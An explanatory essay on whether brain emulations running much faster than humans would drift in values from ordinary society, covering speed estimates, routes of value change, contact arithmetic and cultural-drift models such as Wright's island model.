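# Value divergence of minds running much faster than the rest of humanity

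## Fast minds, subjective time and what divergence means

A mind running on a computer could, in principle, think much faster than the people around it. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through about nineteen years in one ordinary week. Value divergence here means the possibility that such minds would come to care about different things from ordinary people because they had lived through so much more. This matters because several writers on future technology have proposed giving fast minds work on humanity's behalf, including research that ordinary people could not finish in time. People who hand over such work need some assurance that the minds doing it still share their goals. No fast mind exists yet, so the evidence has to come from theory, formal models and cases that resemble a fast mind in some respect, such as officials posted far from home, isolated crews, or groups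 of AI programs left to interact.

### What an emulation is

Most of the literature is about one kind of fast mind, the brain emulation, which is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a specific person that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger, weather or email as that person would.

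Neuroscientists use "emulation" more strictly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, implemented at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a model that mimics a person's recorded opinions doesn't show how that person would change after ten years of new experience, whereas an accurate emulation would change as the person would. People who want a faithful representative are asking for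 that accuracy, which includes the capacity to change.

Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. They have complete wiring maps of a worm's nervous system and a fruit fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of individual synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and that people have fully checked 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Their survey deliberately leaves aside whether an emulation would preserve a personality.

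An emulation could run fast because its speed depends on the computer. The computer simulates the brain in small steps of time, calculating at each step what every neuron and synapse does next. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity and the computer finishes it in a fiftieth of a millisecond, the emulation runs at five times human speed. The emulated person would notice nothing unusual in their own thinking, but the outside world would seem slow to them.

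A living brain has no adjustable speed setting. Its signals travel along axons, the long fibres of nerve cells. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen guesses that axons are about as energy-efficient as metal wires or optical fibre but slower and bulkier. Long-distance wiring of this kind already makes up about half of the human brain, and the skull limits how much more would fit. He also cites "Algernon's law", which says that if evolution could have made a change to the brain and did not, the change probably had no effect on reproductive success or reduced it. There are exceptions, since modern people can easily meet energy needs that would have burdened their ancestors. Even so, he dismisses stimulant drugs, brain training and computer interfaces as weak. He favours a strong method, engineering the genome from which a child grows, but it would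 produce abler people who still experienced time at the normal rate. He writes about ability rather than speed, so this is only indirect evidence about speed. Still, emulation, which he credits with faster processing, is the only method on his list that could let anyone experience a month in a day.

### The speed-up

Write *k* for the speed-up, the number of subjective years a mind lives through in one calendar year. Subjective time is time as the fast mind lives it, calendar time is time as ordinary people count it, and

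subjective time = *k* × calendar time.

| Speed-up *k* | Lived in one calendar hour | In one day | In one week | In one year | Calendar time for 25 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 hours | 5 days | 5 weeks | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2.7 years | 19 years | 1,000 years | 9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | about 2,700 years | about 19,000 years | 1 million years | 13 minutes |

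The rows describe very different situations. At *k* = 5, a representative experiences a four-year term as twenty years, which is a long posting but within ordinary human experience. At 1,000, a generation grows up in nine calendar days. At a million, one calendar day contains about as much subjective time as has passed since Homer.

Running one mind faster would strain its values differently from running many copies at ordinary speed, even though the two might produce similar amounts of research. A thousand copies of one person, working at ordinary speed for a year, put in a thousand person-years of work, but none of them is away for longer than a year. One mind at *k* = 1,000 does the same amount of work in that year but lives through all thousand years in sequence.

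### How fast emulations might really run

Estimates of how fast such minds would run vary widely. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, the fullest account of a society of emulations, takes the cost of running one to be proportional to its speed, probably from a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. If that is right, a year of thought costs the same at any speed in that range. Hanson, an economist, expects emulations to typically run about 1,000 times faster than humans. He assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies standard physics and social science to the resulting world, so any doubt about the hardware also applies to his speed estimates.

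A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates the cost of the hardware and arrives at a speed-up of about 5. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Describing the current state of all those synapses takes several petabytes (millions of gigabytes), which the computer must keep immediately accessible. An H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the type that AI companies use, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs between 10,000 and 40,000 of these chips for memory alone.

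Take 20,000 chips as the central case. Each one looks after about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them for a single step takes about 11 microseconds. The step represents 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, or 100 microseconds, and all the chips must finish it and exchange their results before any of them can begin the next. So the time available for each step is

100 microseconds ÷ *k*.

At *k* = 5 the machine has 20 microseconds. The arithmetic takes 11, which leaves 9 for messages between chips. At *k* = 10 the machine has 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. Beyond *k* = 100 it has less than one microsecond, about the time a single message needs to cross the network and come back, so no time remains for computing.

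The barrier near 10 is mostly financial. Using more chips would put fewer neurons on each and shorten the step, but it would cost more. The barrier near 100 is harder to overcome because it comes from communication, though it still assumes a network of the present kind and a design in which every chip waits for all the others at each step. On the same schedule, Hanson's range would require very short steps. At *k* = 1,000, light travels 30 metres in one step. At a million, it travels 3 centimetres, so a brain that synchronized at every step would have to fit into something the size of a matchbox. Hanson expects such minds to run on specialized, highly parallel hardware rather than GPUs, but nobody has built that hardware.

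Even a speed-up of 5 may be too high. The largest simulation the memo cites, from 2024, ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs at about 1/120 of real time, so a speed-up of 5 would be a 600-fold improvement, with more complicated neurons. The memo reaches 5 largely by assuming that a synapse is updated only when a signal reaches it, and no published benchmark covers that technique on tens of thousands of chips. According to the memo, the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed accounting. The figure is best read as a careful but rough estimate for one type of machine.

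The memo predicts that emulation will arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, guessed in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a first human emulation might come by the late 2040s, give or take decades. The memo puts AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. Even with AGI's help, it estimates that emulation would take at least six more months and more likely over a year, because cultured neurons take months to mature and a cautious team would scan a mouse before a person. By then other software would do most thinking far more cheaply. At a central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at five times human speed costs $8,000 per subjective hour, compared with roughly $200 for a senior professional. Emulations would therefore be worth running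 only for something that only a particular human can offer.

Only some of the worry about divergence depends on *k* being very large. In the most dramatic version, a civilization accumulates centuries of its own history between two meetings of a parliament, which requires a *k* in the thousands. A milder version is possible even at *k* = 5, because ten calendar years would then be fifty subjective ones, longer than most careers. Other routes to divergence hardly depend on *k*. If an employer keeps copying the workers it likes best, the number of rounds of copying matters more than speed, and a botched scan can cause divergence at any speed.

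### Why anyone would want fast representatives

The usual reason for running minds faster is a shortage of calendar time. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and raises the question of whether a concerted effort could achieve it early enough to reduce the risk from AI systems that do not share human aims. Suppose that making advanced AI safe takes ten years of research and only two calendar years remain. A team at *k* = 5 would finish just in time, while a team at *k* = 1,000 would finish in under four days. Karnofsky adds that people could make temporary copies of themselves that run fast for a while and then retire at a slow speed, so nobody would have to live permanently at high speed because of a brief emergency.

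The other motive is deliberation. Some writers hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it ought to value before making irreversible decisions. Fast minds could do the arguing in advance, or serve as a reference for what human values are. Either way, they would be acting as the public's representatives. Divergence threatens this role more than it threatens technical research, because ordinary people can check a proof or test a safety technique even if they no longer trust whoever produced it. They have no comparable way to check a verdict about what matters, since the verdict is a product of the representatives' values.

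The whole idea faces serious objections. The memo expresses doubt that even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike anything the person had known, and it rates long reflection as the hardest use to emulate, speed up and validate. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* acknowledges that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that a project which solved only 5% to 95% of the problem would mainly speed up the development of dangerous AI. That argument concerns whether to start, and a project that succeeded would still face the problem of divergence.

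### Four ways for values to change

Values here are what a person or group ultimately cares about and would act on, as distinct from beliefs, skills and habits. Someone who stops buying a brand of chocolate after learning that children picked the cocoa has gained a new belief, but cared about children all along. Similarly, a fast mind that had learned a great deal could behave very differently while keeping the values it started with, though the distinction is not always this clear.

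Values themselves can change by four routes. *Drift* is undirected change caused by chance and imperfect transmission. In a community of emulations, for example, each newcomer might pick up its attitudes from two or three older colleagues. If those few happen to care little about privacy, the newcomer also cares a little less and passes that on. After many such accidents, the community's attitude to privacy has changed in a way that nobody chose.

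*Adaptation* is a response to new circumstances, incentives or company. Hanson regards it as the main source of new attitudes throughout history, more important than moral progress. For example, he thinks emulations who routinely copy themselves for an afternoon's task, and end the copy afterwards, would stop thinking of this as dying and come to see it as a part of life they choose not to remember. Most people alive today would probably object.

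*Selection* changes which values are common in a population without changing any individual's values. If a firm copies the employees who never ask for holidays and retires the rest, then after several rounds almost everyone left is indifferent to leisure.

*Reflection* is change through reasoning and learning. A representative who spends forty subjective years on moral philosophy might conclude that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Unlike the drifting community, this representative can give reasons, and the public could in principle hear them and either be persuaded or find a flaw.

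The routes mix in practice. A group of emulations that values work above everything may have adapted to long hours, descended from a few workaholics whom employers liked to copy, or reached that view through discussion. An observer who sees only the result cannot tell which. But principals would have good reason to care, because a public might welcome a conclusion that its representatives had reached by reasoning and reject the same conclusion if it came from employers' choices about whom to copy.

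Divergence is a growing difference between the values of the fast minds and those of ordinary society, by any of these routes. Society's values change too, and no gap would open if both sides changed in the same way at the same rate. But at high *k*, the fast minds have far more time to change. At *k* = 1,000, they experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

### Faults in the copy

All four routes assume that the emulation began with the right values, but its values might have been distorted when it was made. Benson-Tilsen mainly means this problem when he warns that emulation carries a higher risk of "value drift" than other ways of enhancing human thought. He argues that the structures beneath the cortex, which carry much of what a person wants and fears, are more physiologically varied than the cortex and so need more scientific work to model accurately. Engineers who tune an emulation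 until it seems to work could get its reasoning right but its motives wrong. One contributor to *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* says that a scan may have to record not only the neurons and synapses but also the density of dozens of kinds of protein in the cell membranes.

A fault of this sort is present from the start and isn't caused by speed or isolation. Friends of the original person might detect it in an afternoon's conversation. A subtler fault would lie in the rules by which the emulated brain changes with experience. Most existing estimates leave out long-term learning, but according to the memo, an emulation without it could form no new memories and would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Any emulation fit to represent people for years must therefore include those rules, which nobody yet knows. The memo compares getting them slightly wrong to taking a drug for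 years, which leaves someone recognizable but with altered learning, emotions and personality.

Such an emulation would pass an interview on its first day but go astray over subjective years. Speed helps somewhat, because a trial copy at *k* = 1,000 would live through ten subjective years in about four days, and its makers could examine the outcome before trusting another copy with anything. But present scanning methods destroy the brain, so they could not compare the copy with the original person, the only one who could have shown how that decade should have gone.

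## The theoretical case that speed separates minds from society

The case for expecting divergence from speed alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fast minds live through long subjective periods while ordinary people live through short ones.
2. The faster a mind runs, the less contact it has with ordinary people in each subjective year.
3. Contact with other people is part of what keeps anyone's values in place.
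4. Therefore the values of fast minds diverge from those of ordinary people.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises. Contact might be only one of several things that keep a community's values stable, along with temperament, memory and books. If its values hardly changed, they would stay close to everyone else's even without contact. So the argument must also assume that these other influences stop keeping values stable over the periods in question. Most of the serious disagreement is about that assumption, though the stated premises also have weaknesses.

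### How long fast minds would live

Premise 1 depends on the hardware, and estimates of the speed-up range from 5 times to a million times or more. In the *Scales* passage of *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues for the high figure by comparing the parts of brains and computers. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between 1 million and 300 million times faster. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could use 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, an emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

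That calculation gives the speed of the best components running without delays. Real chips may fall far short, as the LessWrong memo's estimate of 5 suggests. Hanson accepts that energy and cooling could also lower the limit.

Hanson doesn't expect most emulations to run at top speed. In the Future Thinkers interview *Robin Hanson*, he explains his typical figure of 1,000 as a compromise. He guesses that the emulations' economy would double every month or so, and that jobs would change about as often. A worker who wanted to learn a trade and practise it for a century would have to fit that century into a month, which requires a *k* of about 1,200. Running faster than that costs more and makes it harder to talk to the rest of the city.

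A fast community can also have a much longer history than most of its members experience. The era that Hanson describes lasts a calendar year or two, which is several millennia at the speed of its typical inhabitants, but he expects each mind to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries and retire to a much slower speed. At any moment most emulations would be temporary copies. Hardly any minds would carry their values through the whole era themselves, so they would have to pass them on. Premise 1 is therefore more secure for cultures than for individuals.

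### Talking to slow people

The arithmetic of conversation makes Premise 2 look obvious. At *k* = 1,000, someone's ten-second remark lasts nearly three hours for the fast mind, and a five-minute phone call lasts three and a half days. At a million, the remark takes about four months. If an ordinary person talked full-time to one fast mind, for 2,000 hours a year, the mind would hear 400 hours of talk per subjective year at *k* = 5, two hours at 1,000, and about seven seconds at a million.

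But a fast mind could do other things while a person speaks. A reader of *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012), an essay on fast minds by the engineer Keith Henson, made this point in the comments. Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years his ship was away, and a mind that saw the world run a thousand times slower could manage a thousand times as many projects. It could also hold a thousand conversations at once and hear as much human talk per subjective hour as anyone else does, though it could not have an ordinary friendship with any of those thousand people. Total contact may therefore hold up if enough people take part, while contact with each of them still falls in proportion to *k*.

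The fast mind can also slow down. Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, expects emulations that often talk to humans to run near human speed, and thinks that two emulations of different speeds could talk naturally if the slower one moved temporarily to faster hardware. A biological human can't speed up this way, so the emulation has to slow down instead. A fast mind could also pause while it waits for a reply. If it paused for a day after sending a question, it would experience the exchange as unbroken and would not age in between.

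This is a good objection to the claim that speed makes isolation unavoidable, but slowing down uses up the calendar time that fast minds are supposed to save. Suppose a mind spends a share *s* of its subjective life in ordinary company at human speed, and the rest at speed-up *k*. One subjective year then takes *s* calendar years of company plus (1 − *s*)/*k* calendar years of fast work, so

average speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

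A mind that runs at *k* = 1,000 but spends a tenth of its subjective life with people at ordinary speed averages a speed-up of about 10. Raising *k* to a million leaves the average at about 10, because the mind already spends nearly all its calendar time in company. If it spends only a hundredth of its subjective life in company, the average at *k* = 1,000 is about 91. Planned slow periods involve the same trade-off between company and speed, so a mind that has to finish before a rival can't spend much time in company, unlike one with a decade to spare.

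### What an archive could replace

Contact shapes people's values in several ways, some of which don't require conversation. People learn from others what is happening and what they think of it, and this depends much less on delay than on bandwidth, the amount of information that arrives per second. A gigabit line to a mind at *k* = 1,000,000 would deliver a thousand bits per subjective second, which is too slow for video but several times faster than anyone reads plain text. The mind could also carry a copy of humanity's whole written record and consult it without delay. Keeping up to date would be easy because little happens outside in each subjective year at high *k*. At *k* = 1,000, the mind would have a subjective century to read about five weeks of news.

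So fast minds wouldn't forget what ordinary people value, but it is less clear whether they would keep sharing those values. Catholics and Protestants split even though they read much the same Bible. Living people object to new interpretations and think less of those who adopt them, which a book can't do.

An archive of minds might work better than an archive of books. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. A fast society could wake a copy from its first day and ask what it thought of the present society, and the copy could be appalled. But the fast society would still decide which copies to wake and whether to listen to them. An archive of either kind weakens premise 3 a good deal for honest minds that want to stay close to their principals, but it does much less to restrain minds that no longer want to.

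### One fast society or many

Fast minds might have a large society of their own. In a city of millions of emulations running at the same speed, each member would have friends, critics, courts and newspapers, and would be no more likely than anyone else to develop eccentric values alone. But these checks would come from other fast minds, so if the city as a whole came to think differently about privacy or death, ordinary social pressure would push its members towards the new view. A large fast society therefore protects individuals from drifting alone but does little to keep the group's values close to those of the people it acts for.

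Physics may also limit how large such a society can be. One relevant measure is the delay ratio, the time a message takes to arrive divided by the time of the smallest step in thought, which is roughly the millisecond a neuron needs between firings. When the ratio is low, exchange evens out differences between groups, but when it is very high, each group invents ideas and changes its beliefs much faster than it can exchange them with distant groups, so customs and dialects split. For early humans, a message took months to cross a continent, a ratio above a billion. Today a message crosses the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds, a ratio of a few hundred. On this view, the telegraph and its successors made diverging cultures converge, and speeding up thought a million-fold would reverse that change.

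The table uses a quarter of a second as the delay around the world. The last column shows how far away something can be for light to reach it and return within a tenth of a subjective second, which is about a person's reaction time.

| Speed-up *k* | Delay ratio | Subjective wait for a message around the world | Farthest distance for a natural meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | a quarter of a second | 15,000 km |
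| 1,000 | 250,000 | 4 minutes | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 250 million | 3 days | 15 m |
| 1,000,000,000 | 250 billion | 8 years | 1.5 cm |

The comparison with the time before the telegraph is right for a million-fold speed-up, but three days was fast for a long-distance message then. The Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter from Missouri to California. A million-fold society spread over the whole Earth would be better connected than the United States of 1860, and far better than any ancient empire. At *k* = 1,000 the wait is four minutes, which nobody would expect to split a culture. Signal delay on Earth becomes a strong reason for fragmentation only at speed-ups somewhere above a million, which are the least certain to be possible.

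Henson reaches a more drastic conclusion by assuming that a culture can only be as wide as the distance over which people can talk without noticeable delay. He allows two subjective seconds for a signal's round trip, which at *k* = 1,000,000 gives 300 metres. He imagines each community as a sphere of that diameter in the deep ocean, where the water can cool it, with about 28 million minds in a single layer on its surface. Because the sphere's area shrinks with the square of its diameter, every tenfold increase in speed cuts the population a hundredfold. A community could have 2.8 billion members at 100,000 times human speed, but only 2,800 at 100 million times.

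The sizes of these communities are correct on his assumptions, but several of his longer delays are too high. He says a mind running a million times faster than a human's would wait three days for a reply from the other side of the Earth, but at the speed of light the wait would be about a day and a half. He gives two months for a reply from the Moon, which should be about one month, and 2,169 years for one from the far side of the Earth's orbit, which should be about 63 years.

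In *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the distance over which people can chat has never mattered much to the size of cultures. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks to arrive, and the world still has many cultures now that messages arrive instantly. He adds that cities have grown to about the distance people can commute in an hour. This seems right, and it weakens the delay ratio as a predictor, since delay is evidently neither sufficient nor necessary to split a culture. But if cultures can stay different while their members talk every day, good communication won't guarantee that fast minds agree with their principals.

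The delay ratio also has little bearing on the gap between fast minds and ordinary people, because it describes how fast minds spread over a distance would lose touch with each other. When a fast mind talks to an ordinary person in the next room, nearly all the delay comes from the person's brain, which a faster connection wouldn't speed up.

### Speed as a class division

Hanson expects emulations to meet in virtual reality. He says that minds running a thousand times faster than humans can meet comfortably if they are within 15 kilometres of each other, which matches the figure in the table. In the Future Thinkers interview he says 40 kilometres, which is about right if the signal only has to travel one way. A city is about 15 kilometres across, so his typical emulation can meet anyone in the same city without noticing a delay.

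Inside the city, emulations who often talk to one another gain by running at the same rate, so speeds would cluster at a few standard values. Hanson puts the ratio between neighbouring clusters near eight, so the standard speeds might be 1, 8, 64, 512 and 4,096 times human. An hour's meeting in one cluster would last a full working day for someone in the next one up. Bosses and software engineers would run faster than other workers, because one very fast mind can coordinate a large organization or write a large program by itself. Faster emulations would also tend to be richer and win more arguments, so speed would become a mark of status. The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* predicts "divergent cultures" at different speeds, and Hanson thinks emulations would visit other speeds as an exotic form of travel.

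He also thinks that when minds of different speeds interact, the slower one would tend to be transparent and the faster one opaque, as subordinates today are more open with bosses than bosses are with them. If he is right, ordinary people, the slowest of all, would find it especially hard to inspect the values of their fast representatives.

Much of the cultural separation in this world has little to do with speed, however. An employer who needs many workers copies a whole team, whose members then work together, spend their leisure together and retire together. Hanson expects newly copied teams to quickly create their own cultures, which makes life advice from the experience of other copies of the same person less useful to them. Two such teams could grow apart even if they started with identical memories and ran at the same speed.

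Poverty explains another large difference. Hanson's emulations earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, and he thinks this would push them toward the attitudes of historical farmers, who valued honour, order, religion and hard work more than people in rich countries do now. A well-funded team of fast representatives would not face that pressure, so his book is weaker evidence for an effect of speed than it first appears. The book is also a scenario, and he describes its contents as "educated and often weak guesses". Econlib (2016) argues that, even granting the technology, the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous".

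### Whether fast minds would change any faster

Nothing so far implies that a fast mind changes more in a subjective year than an ordinary person does in a calendar year. An emulation who spends a subjective decade with colleagues, a job and a steady routine might change about as much as an ordinary person does in ten years.

That is a fair correction to the idea that speed makes people volatile, but a gap would still open. If a society at *k* = 5 changes as fast per subjective year as ours does, it goes through fifty years of change in one calendar decade, roughly the change in attitudes between 1976 and 2026. At *k* = 1,000, it goes through as much change in one calendar year as ordinary society has since about 1026. The gap would stay closed only if the fast society's values changed *k* times more slowly per subjective year than ours, or moved in the same direction as ours and then stopped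 until ours caught up.

Fast minds' values might change somewhat more slowly per subjective year. Hanson expects the world to seem calmer to fast minds, which should make their values steadier if, as he believes, people's attitudes shift mainly because their circumstances do. An economy that doubles every month doubles once in 83 subjective years at *k* = 1,000, while today's world economy takes roughly two decades. Working lives of a century or more would also slow the replacement of one generation by the next. But these effects might make change only four or five times slower, perhaps ten, which could be enough to cancel the effect of speed at *k* = 5 but not nearly enough at *k* = 1,000.

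### How a faction could use up the time

Divergence could do harm before fast minds become very different from ordinary people, because a small difference within their own group may be enough. Suppose some researchers enhance their own minds in stages and, as a precaution against side effects, try each new method on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them and blocks every rival AI project, so they have as long as they like to choose the goal of a far more powerful AI. A majority can vote to launch the powerful AI, or to take away the votes of members whose enhancement has gone wrong. The group already has a popular design in which nobody has found a serious flaw, and it plans to study the design at length before voting.

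Then the most recently enhanced quarter realize that the latest method has changed their values. Perhaps they now think a certain kind of fragile engineering is wrong in itself, even where a failure would hurt nobody. If the others find out, these members lose their votes, and if they wait, the next round of enhancement may produce people with different values again. They could admit the change and hope for the best, but they may decide it is less risky to launch the existing design now, while they can still influence the details. They are probably also the most persuasive people in the group, and they could truthfully argue that delay is dangerous because some later generation might conceal a change in its values.

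The danger is that the design has a flaw that more study would have revealed. Parliamentarian CEV had such a flaw. Under this proposal, delegates for each person's idealized wishes would bargain over what a powerful AI should do. It had circulated for years before critics noticed that it would give extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

In this story the enhancement changes people's values, while speed and isolation play no part. Much of the hurry also comes from a voting rule that punishes anyone who admits to having changed, and a rule that protected such people's interests would give them less reason to rush. But a group can feel the same pressure even when nobody is hiding a change in values. Suppose a launch needs two-thirds of the votes, and the camp in favour has 75% but loses one percentage point every subjective year as opinions shift. After about eight subjective years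 it will no longer have enough votes, so it has a reason to launch before then. At *k* = 1,000, eight subjective years pass in about three calendar days, which is all the time ordinary people would have to notice the quarrel and intervene.

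## Mathematical models of drift and contact

The theoretical case for divergence doesn't establish how far a group's values would drift without outside influence, or how much contact would prevent that drift. The geneticist Sewall Wright and others answered similar questions about genes about a century ago, and archaeologists and biologists later applied their equations to things people learn from each other, such as pottery designs. Applying the equations to fast minds mostly requires counting generations in subjective time.

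### Random copying

The simplest model has *N* people, each with one version of a cultural trait, such as a first name or an attitude to privacy. In every generation, *N* learners replace the old members. Each learner copies a random member of the previous generation or, occasionally, invents a new version. No version has an advantage over the others. *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective* (Neiman, 1995) uses this kind of model to explain changes in the decoration of prehistoric pottery from Illinois.

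Chance alone changes how common each version is. Suppose half of a group of 20 emulations think it wrong to read a colleague's memories without permission. Each of the next 20 learners has an even chance of picking up that view, so the number who do is like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. Ten is the most likely result, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual. If thirteen learners pick it up, each learner in the next generation has a 65% chance of doing so, and the share has no tendency to return to half.

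In general, if a share *p* of the group holds a view, the share among the learners has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the expected figure) of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

Small groups drift faster because *N* is in the denominator. With few learners, chance differences in who copies whom don't average out. The figures in the table are for a group that is evenly split on a view at the start, with generations of 25 subjective years and no new inventions.

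| Group size | Typical change in one generation | Average subjective time until everyone agrees | The same in calendar time at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 percentage points | 690 years | 8 months |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 6,900 years | 7 years |
| 20,000 | 0.35 points | 690,000 years | 690 years |

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) explain in *Random drift and culture change* that the average frequency of a set of versions stays the same over time while the spread around that average grows. Someone watching many isolated groups could predict that they would diverge, but not which way any one group would go. If no new versions are invented, the chance that a view eventually takes over equals the share of people who held it at the start, so a view that 90% of the founders share still has a one in ten chance of dying out. Kandler and Crema point out in *Analysing Cultural Frequency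 Data* that when people keep inventing new versions, every version eventually dies out, including the original ones.

A large population gives less protection against drift than the table suggests if most learners copy the same few people. Yeaman, Bshary and Lehmann, in *The effect of innovation and sex-specific migration on neutral cultural differentiation*, track the probability that two learners share a teacher. When everyone is equally likely to teach, that probability is 1/*N*. Suppose instead that in a community of 1,000, half of all learners take their view of privacy from one famous mind. Two random learners then share that teacher a quarter of the time, so the community's view of privacy drifts about as fast as it would in a group of four. If a few very fast minds ran large organizations, as Hanson expects, they could easily have this kind of influence.

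### Whether people copy values at random

Under random copying, a few versions become very common while most stay rare, and the model predicts the shape of this distribution fairly precisely. Bentley and colleagues found a good match in American first names. A census sample of 6.3 million people contained 4,275 different female names and 1,219 male ones. They used only the ratio of these two numbers to predict that the curve for girls' names would be 0.13 steeper than the curve for boys' names. In separate data on babies' names, the difference was 0.14.

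Later work makes this less convincing. Kandler and Crema describe a complete register of Australian first names that did not fit the random-copying model but appeared to fit once analysts removed names with fewer than five bearers. A list of the more popular names can therefore fit the model well even when people are not copying at random. Kandler and Shennan (2013) tested the model on pottery decoration from early farmers in central Europe and concluded that it did not adequately describe the changes they saw.

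If random copying fits names and pots poorly, it should fit values even less well, since people have reasons for their values and resist giving them up. It might still apply in a limited way. Bentley and colleagues warn that the versions in circulation can be equivalent to each other even if other imaginable versions are not. Parents may choose between two fashionable names almost by chance, but hardly any would name a child after an insult. Similarly, a community might drift between stricter and looser views of privacy without approaching indifference about torture. The model is therefore most plausible for questions on which ordinary society already disagrees, and it gives little reason to expect fast minds to drift into values that nearly everyone finds repellent.

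### How many newcomers would be enough

Some of the pottery that Bentley and colleagues studied came from roughly 7,000-year-old farming settlements along 1.3 kilometres of the Merzbach, a small river near Bonn. One settlement left about five times as many pots as another. If potters had copied only others in their own settlement, the smaller settlements should have had a different pattern of common and rare designs from the larger ones. The patterns were almost the same, and the simplest explanation is that potters copied each other throughout the valley, making the settlements one population.

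Wright's island model, from 1931, gives the amount of contact needed for this. The model has many groups of *N* people. In each generation, a share *m* of every group arrives from a common pool, so each group receives *M* = *N* × *m* arrivals. For fast minds, the pool is ordinary society. *F* is the probability that two members of the same group both got their version of a trait from one person inside the group.

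1. Neither of the two may be an arrival, which has probability (1 − *m*)².
2. If both learned inside the group, they had the same teacher with probability 1/*N*.
3. If they had different teachers, those teachers may themselves have got the trait from one person, again with probability *F*.

Once the group has settled down, *F* is the same in each generation, so

*F* = (1 − *m*)² × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *F*].

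When *m* is small and *N* is large, (1 − *m*)² is close to 1 − 2*m*, and dropping the very small terms leaves *F* × (1/*N* + 2*m*) = 1/*N*. Multiplying through by *N* gives

*F* ≈ 1/(1 + 2*M*).

*F* is also the share of the trait's total variation that lies between groups instead of within them. The general formula of Yeaman and colleagues reduces to this one if copying is perfect and nobody invents anything. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) discusses the version for genes, which has 4*M* in place of 2*M* because each person carries two copies of a gene.

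At *k* = 1,000, a 25-year generation passes in about 9 calendar days. If one newcomer arrives from ordinary society each generation, the between-group share of variation is about a third. With five newcomers per generation, it falls to about 9%.

| Arrivals per generation | Between-group share | Typical gap from society on an evenly split view | Time between arrivals at *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
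| 0.1 | 83% | 46 percentage points | 3 months |
| 1 | 33% | 29 points | 9 days |
| 5 | 9% | 15 points | 44 hours |
| 50 | 1% | 5 points | 4 hours |

The third column is included because the between-group shares are easy to misread. At a share of 9%, which may sound like near agreement, a typical fast group would have 35% or 65% support for a view that half of ordinary society holds. With one arrival per generation, a fast group's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. That rate means one newcomer every five years at *k* = 5, which any serious project could manage, but one every 13 minutes at *k* = 1,000,000.

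The size of the group doesn't affect the final result. One newcomer is a tiny minority in a group of a million, but a group that large drifts so slowly that one is enough to limit the drift. Larger groups do take longer to reach the final result. Whitlock and McCauley give a formula for the number of generations until *F* is halfway to its final value. Adapted to traits with one copy per person, with one arrival per generation and *k* = 1,000, it gives about six weeks for a group of 20, six years for a group of 1,000 and nearly six thousand years for a group of a million. If the fast society is large and its members learn from many people, random copying would hardly change it during a project of a few calendar years.

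All this assumes that residents copy a newcomer as readily as they copy each other. Whitlock and McCauley make the same point about animals, since a migrant contributes to gene flow only if it breeds in its new home. In a community at *k* = 1,000, residents would live through 25 years between one recruit and the next, and they might think the new one quaint. If they copied newcomers a tenth as often as they copied each other, ten arrivals would have only the influence that one would have under equal copying. They might equally treat newcomers as representatives of the public and copy them far more than anyone else. A single arrival could then dominate a generation, and the group would stay close to that person's opinions, which could be unusual.

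A low between-group share does not necessarily mean agreement, either. Yeaman and colleagues show that frequent independent invention lowers the share much as migration does, partly by making the members of each group less alike. Wide disagreement within a group limits its use as a representative.

### A random walk with a pull towards society

The island model deals with traits that people either have or lack, but many values are matters of degree, such as how much weight to give future generations. The calculation below is an original illustration for such values. It uses standard mathematics and invented numbers, and is not based on any study of real values.

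Put the average opinion of the fast group and the average opinion of society on the same 100-point scale, and let *x* be the gap between them. Treat society as standing still, which is nearly true at high *k*. In each subjective year the gap changes by a random step that averages zero and has variance σ² (so σ is the typical size of a step). The steps are independent, so their variances add up. After *T* subjective years without contact,

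variance of *x* = *T* × σ².

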